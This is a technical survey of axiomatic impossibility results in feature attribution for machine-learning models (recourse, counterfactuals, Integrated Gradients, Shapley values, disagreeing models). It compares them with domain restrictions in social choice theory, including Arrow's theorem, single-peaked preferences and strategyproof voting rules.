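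Complete methods do badly on this function. With baseline 0, they all give the only feature an attribution of $x^2$. At $x=-2$ this is positive and points to the right, where a step of 1 lowers the output from 4 to 1. The gradient, $2x$, points the right way everywhere except at 0, so the theorem guarantees failure at only one input. Continuity doesn't achieve much here either. The gradient points left for a user at $-0.01$ and right for one at $0.01$, and it counts as continuous only because its values there, $-0.02$ and $0.02$, are both close to zero.

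For the general proof, Fokkema and colleagues use a function shaped like a valley with a flat floor and flat ground on both sides. A small ReLU network can compute this function exactly, so the impossibility holds for every class that contains such networks.

### Which functions allow both

For functions of a single feature, Fokkema and colleagues determine exactly when continuity and recourse sensitivity conflict. Assume that no user has already reached the goal. Let $L$ be the set of inputs from which the user can reach the goal by moving left, and $R$ the set from which moving right works. A continuous, recourse-sensitive attribution exists exactly when each input in $L\cup R$ can be assigned a direction that works for it so that the two resulting sets are separated, meaning that neither contains a point or a limit point of the other.

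For $x^2$ in the example, $L$ is everything up to $\tfrac14$ and $R$ is everything from $-\tfrac14$. Together they cover the whole line, so there is no gap between them. If the user can move by only $\tfrac12$, $L$ ends at $-\tfrac14$ and $R$ starts at $\tfrac14$, and the attribution $A(x)=x$ satisfies both axioms. In general, the axioms clash for $x^2$ when $\delta^2\ge\tau$, so whether a model causes a clash depends on its users as well as its formula.

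With one feature, a model whose output never falls as the feature rises is safe for users who want a higher output, because advice to raise the feature always works. With two features, such a model may not be safe. Suppose a bank approves everyone with $\max(x_1,x_2)\ge1$, and applicants can move by a distance of at most 1. An applicant at $(0.1,-0.1)$ can get approved only by raising the first feature, and one at $(-0.1,0.1)$ only by raising the second. An applicant at $(0,0)$ can raise either feature by 1, but no mixture works, since a diagonal step of length 1 raises each feature to only about 0.71. The advice therefore has to jump from one feature to the other somewhere between the first two applicants.

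If the bank requires $\min(x_1,x_2)\ge1$ instead, the problem disappears. The attribution $\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1),\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_2)\big)$ points to the nearest approved input and varies continuously. Fokkema and colleagues prove that pointing to the nearest approved input satisfies both axioms whenever $f$ is continuous, users can change every feature freely, and the set of approved inputs is convex. They consider this condition very restrictive, although it covers linear and concave models.

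For other goals, they require that the set of inputs that achieve the user's goal varies continuously with $x$, and that exactly one input in this set is nearest to $x$. Excluding inputs instead of models can sometimes satisfy this condition. For example, if the model is $e^{\lVert x\rVert}$ and the user wants to double the output, the best advice is to move straight away from the origin. Only at the origin are all directions equally good, so excluding that one input makes the axioms compatible.

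In classification without constraints, inputs with more than one nearest approved point have probability zero under any smooth distribution. Fokkema and colleagues warn against dismissing them, because everyone close to such an input has a near neighbour who gets very different advice. It may be better to tell the applicant at $(0,0)$ about both options. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving a set of directions as the explanation, which makes a suitable kind of continuity easier to achieve.

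*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) examined explanations that highlight up to four features to people whom a model denied credit. Standard attribution methods could highlight features that were uninformative or misleading for someone seeking a different decision. Some people couldn't have changed the decision at all.

### Seven clashes for counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation lists feature values instead of giving each feature a number, as in "with an income of 50, you would have got the loan". In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) study nine axioms for methods that produce such lists. They consider all classifiers whose features have finitely many values, and find seven sets of jointly incompatible axioms. All seven sets include *Success*, which requires at least one explanation for every input.

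| Axioms besides Success | What the explanation would have to be | Where the clash occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Triviality, Coreness | a non-empty list of values that everyone with this decision shares | people with the same decision share no value |
| Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | some of the input's own values, such that replacing all of them in any way changes the decision | some classifiers with a feature that has three or more values |
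| Novelty, Strong Validity | only new values, which guarantee a different decision to anyone who has them | every such guarantee includes a value the input already has |
| Non-Triviality, Feasibility, Novelty | a non-empty part of the input that has nothing in common with the input | every classifier |
| Feasibility, Weak Validity | part of the input that changes the decision when inserted into the input | every classifier |
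| Non-Triviality, Equivalence, Feasibility | a non-empty part of the input, the same for everyone with this decision | people with the same decision share no value |
| Non-Triviality, Equivalence, Novelty | a non-empty list of new values, the same for everyone with this decision | every value occurs among people with this decision |

None of these axioms compares classifiers, so one classifier is enough to produce each clash. A bank that approves only applicants with both a steady income ($x_1=1$) and a clean record ($x_2=1$) produces six of the seven clashes. Rejected applicants can be $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$. No feature value is common to all three, and each value occurs in at least one of them. For the applicant $(1,0)$, only $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$ together guarantee approval, but this applicant already has $x_1=1$.

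The exception is the clash between Feasibility and Sceptical Validity, which disappears when the class is restricted to classifiers with two-valued features. One can then compare the input with any input that gets a different decision and list the input's values that differ. Each of those values has only one alternative, and replacing them all changes the decision.

Restricting the class of models does not help when the axioms contradict each other for every classifier. For Non-Triviality with Coreness, the restriction that works leaves very few classifiers. If all approved applicants have a steady income, then everyone without one is rejected, whatever their other features, so the only value that all rejected applicants could share is the lack of a steady income. For a yes-or-no classifier, both groups have a shared value only if a single two-valued feature determines the decision.

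Amgoud and Cooper prove that the remaining combinations of axioms are compatible, except those that include an axiom but leave out another that it implies. Nearly all existing methods search for new values that would change the decision about this applicant, with no guarantee that the same values would change the decision about anyone else. These methods can satisfy Success, Novelty and Weak Validity together.

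### Slopes and totals

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves an impossibility result for piecewise linear models. Its axiom of *weak dependence* requires attributions to be constant within each linear region and to depend only on the weights and bias there. The gradient satisfies this axiom.

Their version of completeness is broader than the usual one. It requires a formula that recovers $f(x)-f(x')$ from $x$, $x'$ and the attributions at both points. Under the usual definition, even the single model $f=x_1$ would produce a contradiction, because the attributions would have to sum to $x_1-x_1'$, which varies within the model's only region. The broader definition allows linear models, since a formula can multiply the weights by $x-x'$.

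But the same formula has to work for every model, so it fails if two models have the same attributions but different changes in output. With baseline 0 and input 2, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\tfrac12)$ both have slope 0 at the baseline and slope 1 at the input, but the first rises by 1 and the second by $\tfrac32$. Because the slopes are the same, no formula can compute both increases from them.

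Srinivas and Fleuret extend this to other attributions by counting. With $D$ features, the linear formula in a region has $D$ weights and a bias, but the attributions are only $D$ numbers. They conclude that different formulas must share the same attributions. (Strictly, this needs a further assumption, such as that the attributions depend continuously on the weights and bias. Otherwise one could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits.)

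The clash disappears for linear models and when the baseline and input lie in the same region. It also disappears for ReLU networks without bias terms, where $f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x$, so the gradient is enough to recover the output.

To show what the conflict means for IG, Srinivas and Fleuret use a function that equals $x_1+3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1+x_2$ when both exceed 1. Their function drops to zero elsewhere, but the ReLU network

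$$x_1+3x_2+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-1)$$

agrees with it in both of these regions and has no jumps. With baseline $(0,0)$, the attributions are:

| Input | Slopes at the input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| $(1.5,1.5)$ | $(3,1)$ | $(2.5,3.5)$ |
| $(2,2)$ | $(3,1)$ | $(4,4)$ |
| $(4,4)$ | $(3,1)$ | $(10,6)$ |

The output is always more sensitive to the first feature, but IG attributes more to the second feature at $(1.5,1.5)$. The network is a sum of one-feature functions, so every method that satisfies completeness and separability, including the single-baseline Shapley value, gives the same attributions as IG. The conflict therefore does not depend on how a method divides interactions.

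Srinivas and Fleuret's way out is to attribute part of the output to the network's biases, using the identity

$$f(x)=\nabla_x f\cdot x+\nabla_b f\cdot b,$$

where $b$ lists all the biases. This satisfies both axioms, but the result may say little about the features. For $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-z)$ at $z=2$, the whole output goes to the outer bias and none to the input. When Srinivas and Fleuret combine the terms into a single number per pixel, they acknowledge that the conflict returns.

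### Equally good models that disagree

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider the set of models that one training procedure could have produced, for example with different random seeds. Each model $f$ gives feature $j$ an overall importance $\varphi_j(f)\ge0$, such as its average absolute SHAP value. They want a ranking of the features with three properties:

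- It is *faithful* if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model in the set.
- It is *decisive*, which Caraker and colleagues call "complete", if it places one feature above the other in every pair.

Suppose two models $f$ and $f'$ disagree about features $j$ and $k$, with $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$ but $\varphi_k(f')>\varphi_j(f')$. A decisive ranking places one of them first, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, it also places $j$ first for $f'$. But a ranking faithful to $f'$ must place $k$ first, so no ranking has all three properties. Caraker and colleagues checked this proof in the proof assistant Lean.

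Two models are enough to make the three properties conflict, even though each model alone allows a ranking that has all three. Excluding either model would remove the conflict, but there may be no reason to prefer one over the other. The recourse theorem differs because a single function can have no acceptable attribution.

The theorem is almost obvious, since no ranking can agree with two rankings that contradict each other. The more substantial claim is that ordinary training produces such contradictions. Suppose income and savings are statistically interchangeable in the training data. Swapping these two inputs of a trained model gives a model with the same expected error but with the two features' importances swapped. If the training procedure favours neither feature, both orders of importance are equally likely.

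Caraker and colleagues list three ways to avoid the impossibility result: uncorrelated features, a procedure that always produces the same model, and a procedure with a built-in preference for certain features. The first isn't reliable, because the swapping argument doesn't depend on correlation. Two independent features with equal effects can also swap order from one training run to the next, and two correlated features can keep a stable order if one has a much larger effect.

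For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues also estimate how lopsided the importances become. A boosting procedure builds its trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. If two features have correlation $\rho$ and the procedure picks one of them first, only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the other's variance is still new information. Assuming that importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on a feature, they derive the ratio

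$$\frac{\varphi_{\text{first}}}{\varphi_{\text{other}}}=\frac1{1-\rho^2},$$

which is about 5.3 at $\rho=0.9$. The ratios of split counts that they measured were mostly quite different:

| | $\rho=0.3$ | $\rho=0.7$ | $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 |
| Trees of depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
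| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 |

For trees with a single split, much of the gap arises because one split captures at most $2/\pi$ of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Replacing $\rho^2$ by $(2/\pi)\rho^2$ lowers the prediction at $\rho=0.9$ to about 2.1. For the deepest trees, the ratio hardly depends on the correlation, so the formula seems to leave out the main cause of the imbalance. Caraker and colleagues call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction.

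The ratio also depends on the kind of model. In a random forest, which trains its trees independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. For Lasso, a linear regression that sets some weights to zero, Caraker and colleagues give an infinite ratio at any positive correlation. This claim is too strong, since Lasso often keeps two moderately correlated features when both improve the predictions.

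Their remedy is to train many models independently and average the importances. Interchangeable features have the same expected importance, so they tie in the averaged ranking, which is therefore no longer decisive. On artificial data with $\rho=0.9$, the order of two correlated features differed between runs in 18.7% of cases with a single model and in 3.7% with an average over 25 models. Resampling the data used to compute SHAP values for a single model didn't help, because the disagreement is between models.

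Pairs of features with a small but real difference in importance can require many more models. Caraker and colleagues estimate that keeping reversals below 5% requires about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the average difference in importance and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation across models. The most unstable pair in a breast cancer dataset would require about 120 models.

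The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but it can be wrong about the model in use. Suppose one model relies only on income and an equally good one only on savings. The average gives both features the same importance, but if the first model rejected an applicant, savings played no part in the rejection.

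## Domain restrictions in social choice and what carries over

Combining several models' rankings of features resembles combining several voters' rankings of the options in an election. Since the 1940s, social choice theorists have studied how solutions to the voting problem depend on the domain, the set of combinations of ballots that a voting rule has to handle.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that turns the voters' rankings into one collective ranking. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, list the domain as an explicit premise alongside his other conditions:

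- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule produces a collective ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers one option to another, it also comes higher in the collective ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of two options depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- *Nondictatorship*: there is no voter whose preferences always prevail.

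With at least two voters and three options, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority rule, which compares the options pair by pair, fails on these ballots:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
| Second choice | $b$ | $c$ | $a$ |
| Third choice | $c$ | $a$ | $b$ |

Two of the three voters prefer $a$ to $b$, two prefer $b$ to $c$, and two prefer $c$ to $a$, so the result is a cycle instead of a ranking. Majority rule meets the other three conditions, so only the unrestricted domain condition excludes it.

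Arrow's theorem shows that only dictatorships satisfy its axioms. The standard proof starts with a group of voters that always gets its way and repeatedly finds a smaller group within it that also does, until a single voter remains. Each step uses ballots with a particular pattern, and Le Breton and Weymark point out that a smaller domain may not contain them. Shapley's proof similarly depends on the domain containing unanimity games.

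### Single-peaked preferences

In 1948, the economist Duncan Black considered options that lie on a line, such as tax rates. A voter's preferences are *single-peaked* if, on each side of the voter's favourite, the voter likes options less the further away they are. Formally, if $p$ is the favourite and $b$ lies between $p$ and $a$, the voter prefers $b$ to $a$.

On the line $a<b<c$, voter 3 breaks this condition by ranking $c$ first, $a$ second and $b$ last, although $b$ lies between $a$ and $c$. Reordering the line doesn't help, because a voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle option last, and every option in the table is ranked last by some voter.

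*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives a short proof that an odd number of single-peaked voters never produces a cycle. In the cycle above, one majority prefers $c$ to $a$ and another prefers $a$ to $b$. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so some voter must rank $c$ above $a$ above $b$. This is impossible because $b$ is the middle option, and single-peaked voters never rank the middle option last. The cycle in the other direction is impossible for the same reason, since it would need a voter who ranks $a$ above $c$ above $b$.

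Black also found that the median voter's favourite defeats every other option if the number of voters is odd. Suppose three councillors want budgets of 30, 40 and 50 million. A budget of 40 million defeats any lower one with the votes of the second and third councillors, and any higher one with the votes of the first and second. With an odd number of voters, majority rule also satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except the unrestricted domain.

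With an even number of voters, ties can make the majority relation intransitive. If two voters rank the options $b,a,c$ and two rank them $c,b,a$, then $a$ ties with $c$ and $c$ ties with $b$, but everyone prefers $b$ to $a$. To fix this, Le Breton and Weymark describe adding "phantom" voters with fixed single-peaked preferences, using one fewer phantom than there are real voters. The total is then odd, and the real voters still win whenever they all agree.

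The restriction also improves other voting rules. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) proves that if preferences are single-peaked and every ballot ranks all the candidates, the candidate with the most last-place votes can't win. Only the candidates at the two ends of the line can be ranked last, so whichever of them is ranked last more often is last on over half the ballots and would lose any final round.

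### Strategic voting

A rule that picks one winner is *strategyproof* if no voter can ever get a better result by submitting a false ballot. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more options and an unrestricted domain, every strategyproof rule under which each option can win is a dictatorship.

Averaging the councillors' ideal budgets, for example, isn't strategyproof. Honest reports of 30, 40 and 50 give 40, but the first councillor can report 0 and bring the average down to 30. Under the median rule, the same lie leaves the result at 40. Reporting more than 40 would raise the median, which the first councillor likes even less.

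Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that there are many such rules for single-peaked preferences. His rules add fixed phantom peaks, one fewer than the number of voters, and take the median of all the peaks. With phantoms at 20 and 35, the councillors get 35. With both phantoms at 0, they get the lowest real peak, 30. Moulin proved that these are the only strategyproof rules that treat all voters alike and never choose an option when everyone prefers another.

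There is also a domain between these two. Elkind and colleagues cite a theorem by Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly about all combinations of ballots for which some option defeats every other by majority. For an odd number of voters and at least three options, the three domains compare as follows:

| Domain | Strategyproof, non-dictatorial rules under which every option can win |
|---|---|
| All combinations of rankings | none |
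| Those in which one option defeats all others | exactly one, which elects that option |
| Single-peaked on a fixed line | many, including the median and the lowest peak |

Each domain contains the one below it. Shrinking the domain thus turns an impossibility into uniqueness, and shrinking it further destroys the uniqueness.

### Two budgets at once

Majority rule becomes unstable again when voters decide several things together. Suppose the three councillors set one budget for parks and one for roads, and each prefers whichever pair of budgets is closest to their ideal pair. The table shows the distances from each councillor's ideal pair.

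| Proposal (parks, roads) | Ideal $(40,40)$ | Ideal $(100,40)$ | Ideal $(40,100)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(60,60)$ | 28.3 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| $(79,79)$ | 55.2 | 44.3 | 44.3 |
| $(79,2)$ | 54.5 | 43.4 | 105.5 |
| $(2,2)$ | 53.7 | 105.1 | 105.1 |

Each proposal defeats the one above it by two votes to one, yet all three councillors prefer the first proposal to the last. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that for preferences like these, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, unless there is a point that no other point defeats. Such a point exists only if the voters' ideal points are arranged very symmetrically, so whoever decides the order of the votes can usually decide the result.

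Strategyproofness is easier to satisfy here. If the councillors take the median for each budget separately, the result is $(40,40)$, and none of them can gain by lying. But two of them prefer $(60,60)$. A restriction that makes one list of axioms compatible may therefore leave another list incompatible.

Extending the definition of single-peakedness to more dimensions doesn't solve the problem. Elkind and colleagues prove that, under one such definition, every combination of ballots on up to 16 options is single-peaked in three dimensions, so the restriction excludes nothing in elections of that size.

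### Small domains that still force a dictator

Many natural restrictions on preferences leave Arrow's conclusion intact. *Social welfare functions when preferences are convex, strictly monotonic, and continuous* (Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite, 1979) proves that the conclusion still holds for choices about the amounts of three or more public goods, when everyone always wants more of each good and has convex, continuous preferences.

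Their method looks for *free triples*, sets of three options that voters may rank in any way. By Arrow's theorem, each free triple has a dictator. If two free triples have two options in common, they must have the same dictator, because two different voters can't both decide the order of the shared pair. If enough triples overlap in this way, one voter dictates the whole ranking. For example, if there are four options and everyone agrees which is worst, only 6 of the 24 rankings without ties remain, but the other three options form a free triple, so there is still a dictator.

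Single-peaked domains contain no free triples, because nobody ranks the middle of any three options last. Le Breton and Weymark conclude from their survey that some version of Arrow's theorem typically holds on the economic domains of interest, and that single-peaked preferences on a line are the exception.

Aswal, Chatterji and Sen (1999), in *Dictatorial Domains*, prove a similar result for strategyproofness. They call two options a and b connected if some admissible ranking puts a first and b second, and another puts b first and a second. Suppose the options can be listed so that the second is connected to the first, and every later one is connected to at least two before it. Then every strategyproof rule that always elects a unanimous favourite is a dictatorship.

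With $M$ options, a domain of only $4M-6$ rankings can meet this condition. For ten options, that is 34 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. The single-peaked domain on a fixed line is about fifteen times larger, with 512 rankings, yet it allows Moulin's rules, so a smaller domain can be worse than a larger one. In the single-peaked domain, only neighbouring options are connected, so no three options are all connected to each other.

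Another helpful property of the single-peaked domain is that everyone who ranks the lowest option $a$ first must rank its neighbour $b$ second. A two-voter rule can therefore elect voter 1's favourite unless it is $a$, in which case voter 2 chooses between $a$ and $b$. Voter 1 can't gain by lying, because the rule gives them at worst their second choice, and when it does, no lie would get them $a$. *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains* (Chatterji and Zeng, 2022) shows that, for a class of roughly one-dimensional domains, a non-dictatorial strategyproof rule exists exactly when there is an option like $a$, where everyone who ranks it first has the same second choice. Kalai and Muller (1977) characterized the domains that allow a non-dictatorial rule of Arrow's kind.

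### Are real electorates single-peaked?

Almost no real electorates are strictly single-peaked. According to Elkind and colleagues, the public database PrefLib contains no single-peaked election with complete rankings. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) shows that one voter can break the condition. If many voters rank four options $a,b,c,d$ and many others rank them $d,c,b,a$, adding one voter with the ranking $a,b,d,c$ means the electorate is no longer single-peaked. Researchers therefore measure how far an electorate is from being single-peaked, for instance by counting the voters one would have to remove.

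Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, cite one earlier study that measured this distance and found that most elections were far from single-peaked. They also collected 7,582 "elections", most of which had an option that defeated every other. But these were mainly sports results, music charts and rankings by indicators, so they are weak evidence about voters.

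The two findings are compatible, because single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding cycles. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) proves that single-peaked elections are very unlikely if voters' rankings are independent and uniformly random. With three options, an election is single-peaked on some line if and only if at least one option is never ranked last. For 25 such voters, the chance of this is about 1 in 8,400, but a majority cycle occurs only about 8% of the time.

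Discussion may also bring an electorate closer to the single-peaked domain. List, Luskin and colleagues (2012), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, compared people's preferences before and after organized deliberation and found them closer to single-peaked afterwards, especially on less prominent issues.

### Measuring how often an axiom holds

If an assumption fails slightly, it may be more useful to know how often a rule breaks an axiom than whether it ever does. *The probability of satisfying axioms* (Bardier, 2025) puts a probability distribution on the cases and defines the degree to which a rule satisfies an axiom as the probability that it does. If three voters each rank three options at random, majority rule produces a ranking with probability $\tfrac{17}{18}$, since 12 of the 216 possible combinations of ballots produce a cycle.

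Bardier also records the probability that a rule satisfies several axioms at once. In one of his examples, a rule satisfies one axiom in 80% of cases, another in 40%, and both in 35%. He measures how compatible the axioms are by treating them as players in a cooperative game and using the Shapley value. He characterizes this value on the restricted class of games that such probabilities can produce.

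The results depend on the distribution from which ballots or networks are sampled. Networks with random weights don't represent trained networks, just as uniformly random ballots don't represent a real electorate. Applying Bardier's measure to attribution would therefore require sampling networks produced by the training procedures people actually use. The findings would apply to typical models. This is weaker than a guarantee, but it could still be useful when Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem rules one out.

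### Comparison with attribution

In voting, a case consists of one ranking per voter. In attribution, it consists of a model, an input and a baseline, and the model class restricts only the model. When the order of the alternatives along a line is fixed, single-peakedness is a condition on each ballot separately, so replacing one single-peaked ballot with another never leaves the domain. Strategyproofness compares cases that differ in one ballot, so it still constrains voting rules on this domain. Linearity involves weighted sums of models, and the sum of two networks with 100 hidden units each may need 200. Restricting the class to one architecture can therefore exclude many of these sums and make linearity a much weaker constraint.

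Elkind and colleagues describe an algorithm that decides whether an election is single-peaked, and finds a suitable line if it is, in time proportional to the size of the ballots. A network's membership in a broad class, such as the continuous piecewise linear functions, follows from its architecture. But for a narrow class, such as the separable functions, running the network on a finite number of inputs can refute membership but can't establish it. Voters and model owners may also have an incentive to go outside the assumed class. Moulin's theorem assumes that even dishonest voters submit single-peaked ballots, which election officials can enforce by rejecting any others. A bank that knows how its model will be explained could choose one outside the assumed class, and a loan applicant can't reject it.

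Bardier distinguishes punctual axioms, which apply to each case separately, from relational axioms, which compare the results in different cases. Weak Pareto is punctual, like completeness. Independence of irrelevant alternatives and strategyproofness are relational, like linearity and the other cross-model axioms. Some versions of Arrow's theorem concern a single combination of ballots and replace independence with a condition that applies within that combination. Nondictatorship requires the domain to contain a certain kind of case, so it belongs to neither group.

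Some domain restrictions can be justified independently of the result they make possible. Even without knowing Arrow's theorem, one can see why a person who wants a tax rate of 20% would prefer 40% to 70%. Some restrictions in attribution are equally natural. Sun and Sundararajan's multilinear class suits their example because spending equals amount times price times exchange rate. Assuming that a trained network has no interactions whose strength varies is much harder to justify if the only reason is that IG and the Shapley value would then agree.

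Domain restrictions are easier to enforce in attribution than in social choice, because engineers can build a model to belong to a given class, while nobody can forbid voters to hold unusual preferences. A regulator could, for example, require lenders to use models that are sums of one-feature functions, for which completeness and separability determine the attributions. The restriction would then hold by construction, though the models might be less accurate.

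Voting theorists mostly restrict domains to avoid impossibility theorems. In attribution, someone who restricts the class of models may also rely on a uniqueness theorem, which can fail on the smaller class. If they dismiss Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility result because real networks form a narrower class, they also need to check that the Shapley value is still unique on the games those networks induce before citing Shapley's theorem, which is stated for the class of all games.

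### Arrow's theorem and equally good models

Caraker and colleagues compared Arrow's theorem with their own result, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and decisive when equally good models disagree. They tried to derive both from one general theorem and concluded that any such theorem would be trivial. Their stability condition requires a single ranking for all the models, whereas Arrow allows the collective ranking to change with every ballot and still reaches an impossibility.

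The two proofs have little in common, and single-peakedness confirms the difference. If one model ranks three features $a,b,c$ and another ranks them $c,b,a$, both rankings are single-peaked on the same line, but no single ranking is faithful to both models. Escaping Caraker and colleagues' theorem by restricting the models requires that no two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, which is close to unanimity.

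But Caraker and colleagues go too far in claiming that Arrow's main point has no counterpart in attribution, because it applies whenever someone combines the rankings of several models. Three equally good models could disagree about income, savings and age in the same way as the three voters above, and a majority vote would then produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Their remedy avoids this by averaging each feature's importance across the models. The order of two features then depends only on the importances of those two, and the averages always produce a ranking, possibly with ties. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the method uses the sizes of the importances as well as their order. This requires the sizes to be comparable between models, which is reasonable if all the models predict the same quantity in the same units.

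Caraker and colleagues suggest Amartya Sen's liberal paradox of 1970 as a closer analogue to their theorem. Sen gave each of two people the right to decide the order of one pair of options, and showed that these rights can conflict with preferences that everyone shares. The similarity is limited. Sen's two people can have rights over different pairs, and these conflict only through the shared preferences, whereas two models that disagree about the same pair of features conflict directly.

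Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem seems closer to Arrow's than either comparison suggests. Its attributions can depend on the whole model, as Arrow's collective ranking can depend on all the ballots. Both theorems also use an axiom that requires the same answer for cases that may differ in other respects. Independence requires the same collective ranking of two options for any two sets of ballots that agree on that pair, and completeness requires the same attribution for any two one-feature models with the same change in output.

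## Whether axioms about other models bind the explanation of one model

Linearity and the other cross-model axioms compare the attributions of different models, but a person who asks for an explanation usually cares about only one. Suppose a bank's network gives 2 points for a steady income ($x_1=1$), 1 point for a clean repayment record ($x_2=1$), and 3 more points for having both:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=2x_1+x_2+3x_1x_2.$$

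An applicant who has both scores 6 points more than someone who has neither. IG and the single-baseline Shapley value both give income 3.5 of these points and the record 2.5. The applicant could object to the axiomatic argument for these numbers as follows:

1. I want an explanation of $f$, the network that scored me.
2. The uniqueness theorems reach a single answer only by using axioms that relate $f$ to other networks.
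3. It makes no difference to me how anyone would explain those other networks.
4. So the theorems give me no reason to accept 3.5 and 2.5.

Applied to $f$ alone, the usual axioms barely constrain the attributions. Neither feature is a dummy and the two aren't interchangeable, so only completeness has any effect, and it allows $(6,0)$ and even $(-4,10)$.

### How many functions should an axiom cover?

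Sun and Sundararajan raise a milder version of this objection. In their applications, such as dividing a rise in a firm's spending, the analyst already knows the function when choosing a method. Axioms that allow only one method across all cost functions may still allow several for that particular function. They therefore want theorems that "quantify less universally" over functions. A smaller class can also require fewer axioms. For example, their theorem for multilinear functions doesn't need proportionality, which Friedman and Moulin had criticized because it applies to only some combinations of baseline and input.

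If knowing the function justifies ignoring some other functions, it seems to justify ignoring all of them. But if the class contained only the spending function, any three numbers that sum to the rise of 86 would satisfy completeness and dummy. The multilinear class gives a unique answer because it contains the simple products that make up the spending function and leaves out the functions on which IG and the Shapley value disagree.

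The argument also depends on who chooses the method. An analyst inside the firm knows the function, but a programmer who writes an attribution library doesn't, and neither does a regulator who prescribes a method before the banks have trained their models. The programmer and the regulator need a rule for many models, so unlike the applicant, they have a reason to care about cross-model axioms.

### The same objection to Arrow's theorem

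Economists had a similar dispute about Arrow's theorem, which concerns a single rule that must cover every possible combination of preferences. Ian Little, and later Paul Samuelson, objected that a society has only one set of preferences at a time. They saw no reason why its collective ranking should have to agree with the rankings it would have adopted if people had wanted other things.

In 1976, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and also Robert Parks, replied with impossibility theorems for a single combination of preferences. Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, give a short version for two people. Independence of irrelevant alternatives rules nothing out when there is only one combination, so they replace it with *neutrality*, which requires that if everyone orders $w$ and $z$ the same way as $x$ and $y$, the collective order of $w$ and $z$ must match that of $x$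 and $y$.

Suppose person 1 ranks three options in the order $a,b,c$ and person 2 ranks them $c,a,b$. Both prefer $a$ to $b$, so $a$ comes above $b$ in the collective ranking. They disagree about $a$ and $c$. If $a$ comes above $c$, person 1 has won a disagreement, and by neutrality person 1 wins all of them and is a dictator. If $c$ comes above $a$, person 2 is the dictator. If $a$ and $c$ tie, neutrality makes $b$ and $c$ tie too, since the two people disagree about them in the same way. Then $a$ and $b$ would also tie, which is impossible because $a$ comes above $b$.

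This answers the objection that Arrow's conditions concern imaginary preferences, but it relies on neutrality, which Samuelson attacked with an example in which two people share 100 chocolates. If moving one chocolate from a person who has all 100 to the other is an improvement, neutrality implies that moving all 100 is also an improvement. Feldman and Serrano answer that society could treat all the divisions as equally good, and that majority voting is also neutral.

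The proof also needs enough disagreement between the rankings in the one combination. If person 1 ranks the options $a,c,b$ instead, both people put $b$ last, and majority voting satisfies all the other conditions. Parks's theorem needs at least 27 options for three people, while Feldman and Serrano need only three options but assume a stronger form of neutrality.

### Neyman's theorem

Abraham Neyman's *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* shows that, for Shapley value attribution, one network contains nearly enough variety to replace a large class of models. For a game $v$ and a coalition $S$, let $v_S(T)=v(S\cap T)$, so that players outside $S$ contribute nothing. If $v$ is the single-baseline game of a network, $v_S$ is the game of the same network with every feature outside $S$ held at its baseline value. Neyman shows that efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity determine the Shapley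 value of $v$ even when they are applied only to games built by adding and subtracting the games $v_S$.

This is possible because the class already contains the pieces that Shapley's proof uses:

$$c_T\,u_T=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v_S,$$

where $u_T$ is the unanimity game of $T$ and $c_T$ is its weight in $v$. The only other games the proof needs are the pieces with $c_T\neq0$ and their partial sums. For the bank's network, these are the pieces:

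| Network | Formula | Attributions | Axioms used |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ with the record held at 0 | $2x_1$ | $(2,0)$ | dummy, completeness |
| $f$ with income held at 0 | $x_2$ | $(0,1)$ | dummy, completeness |
| $f$ minus the two networks above | $3x_1x_2$ | $(1.5,1.5)$ | symmetry, completeness |
| $f$ itself | $2x_1+x_2+3x_1x_2$ | $(3.5,2.5)$ | additivity |

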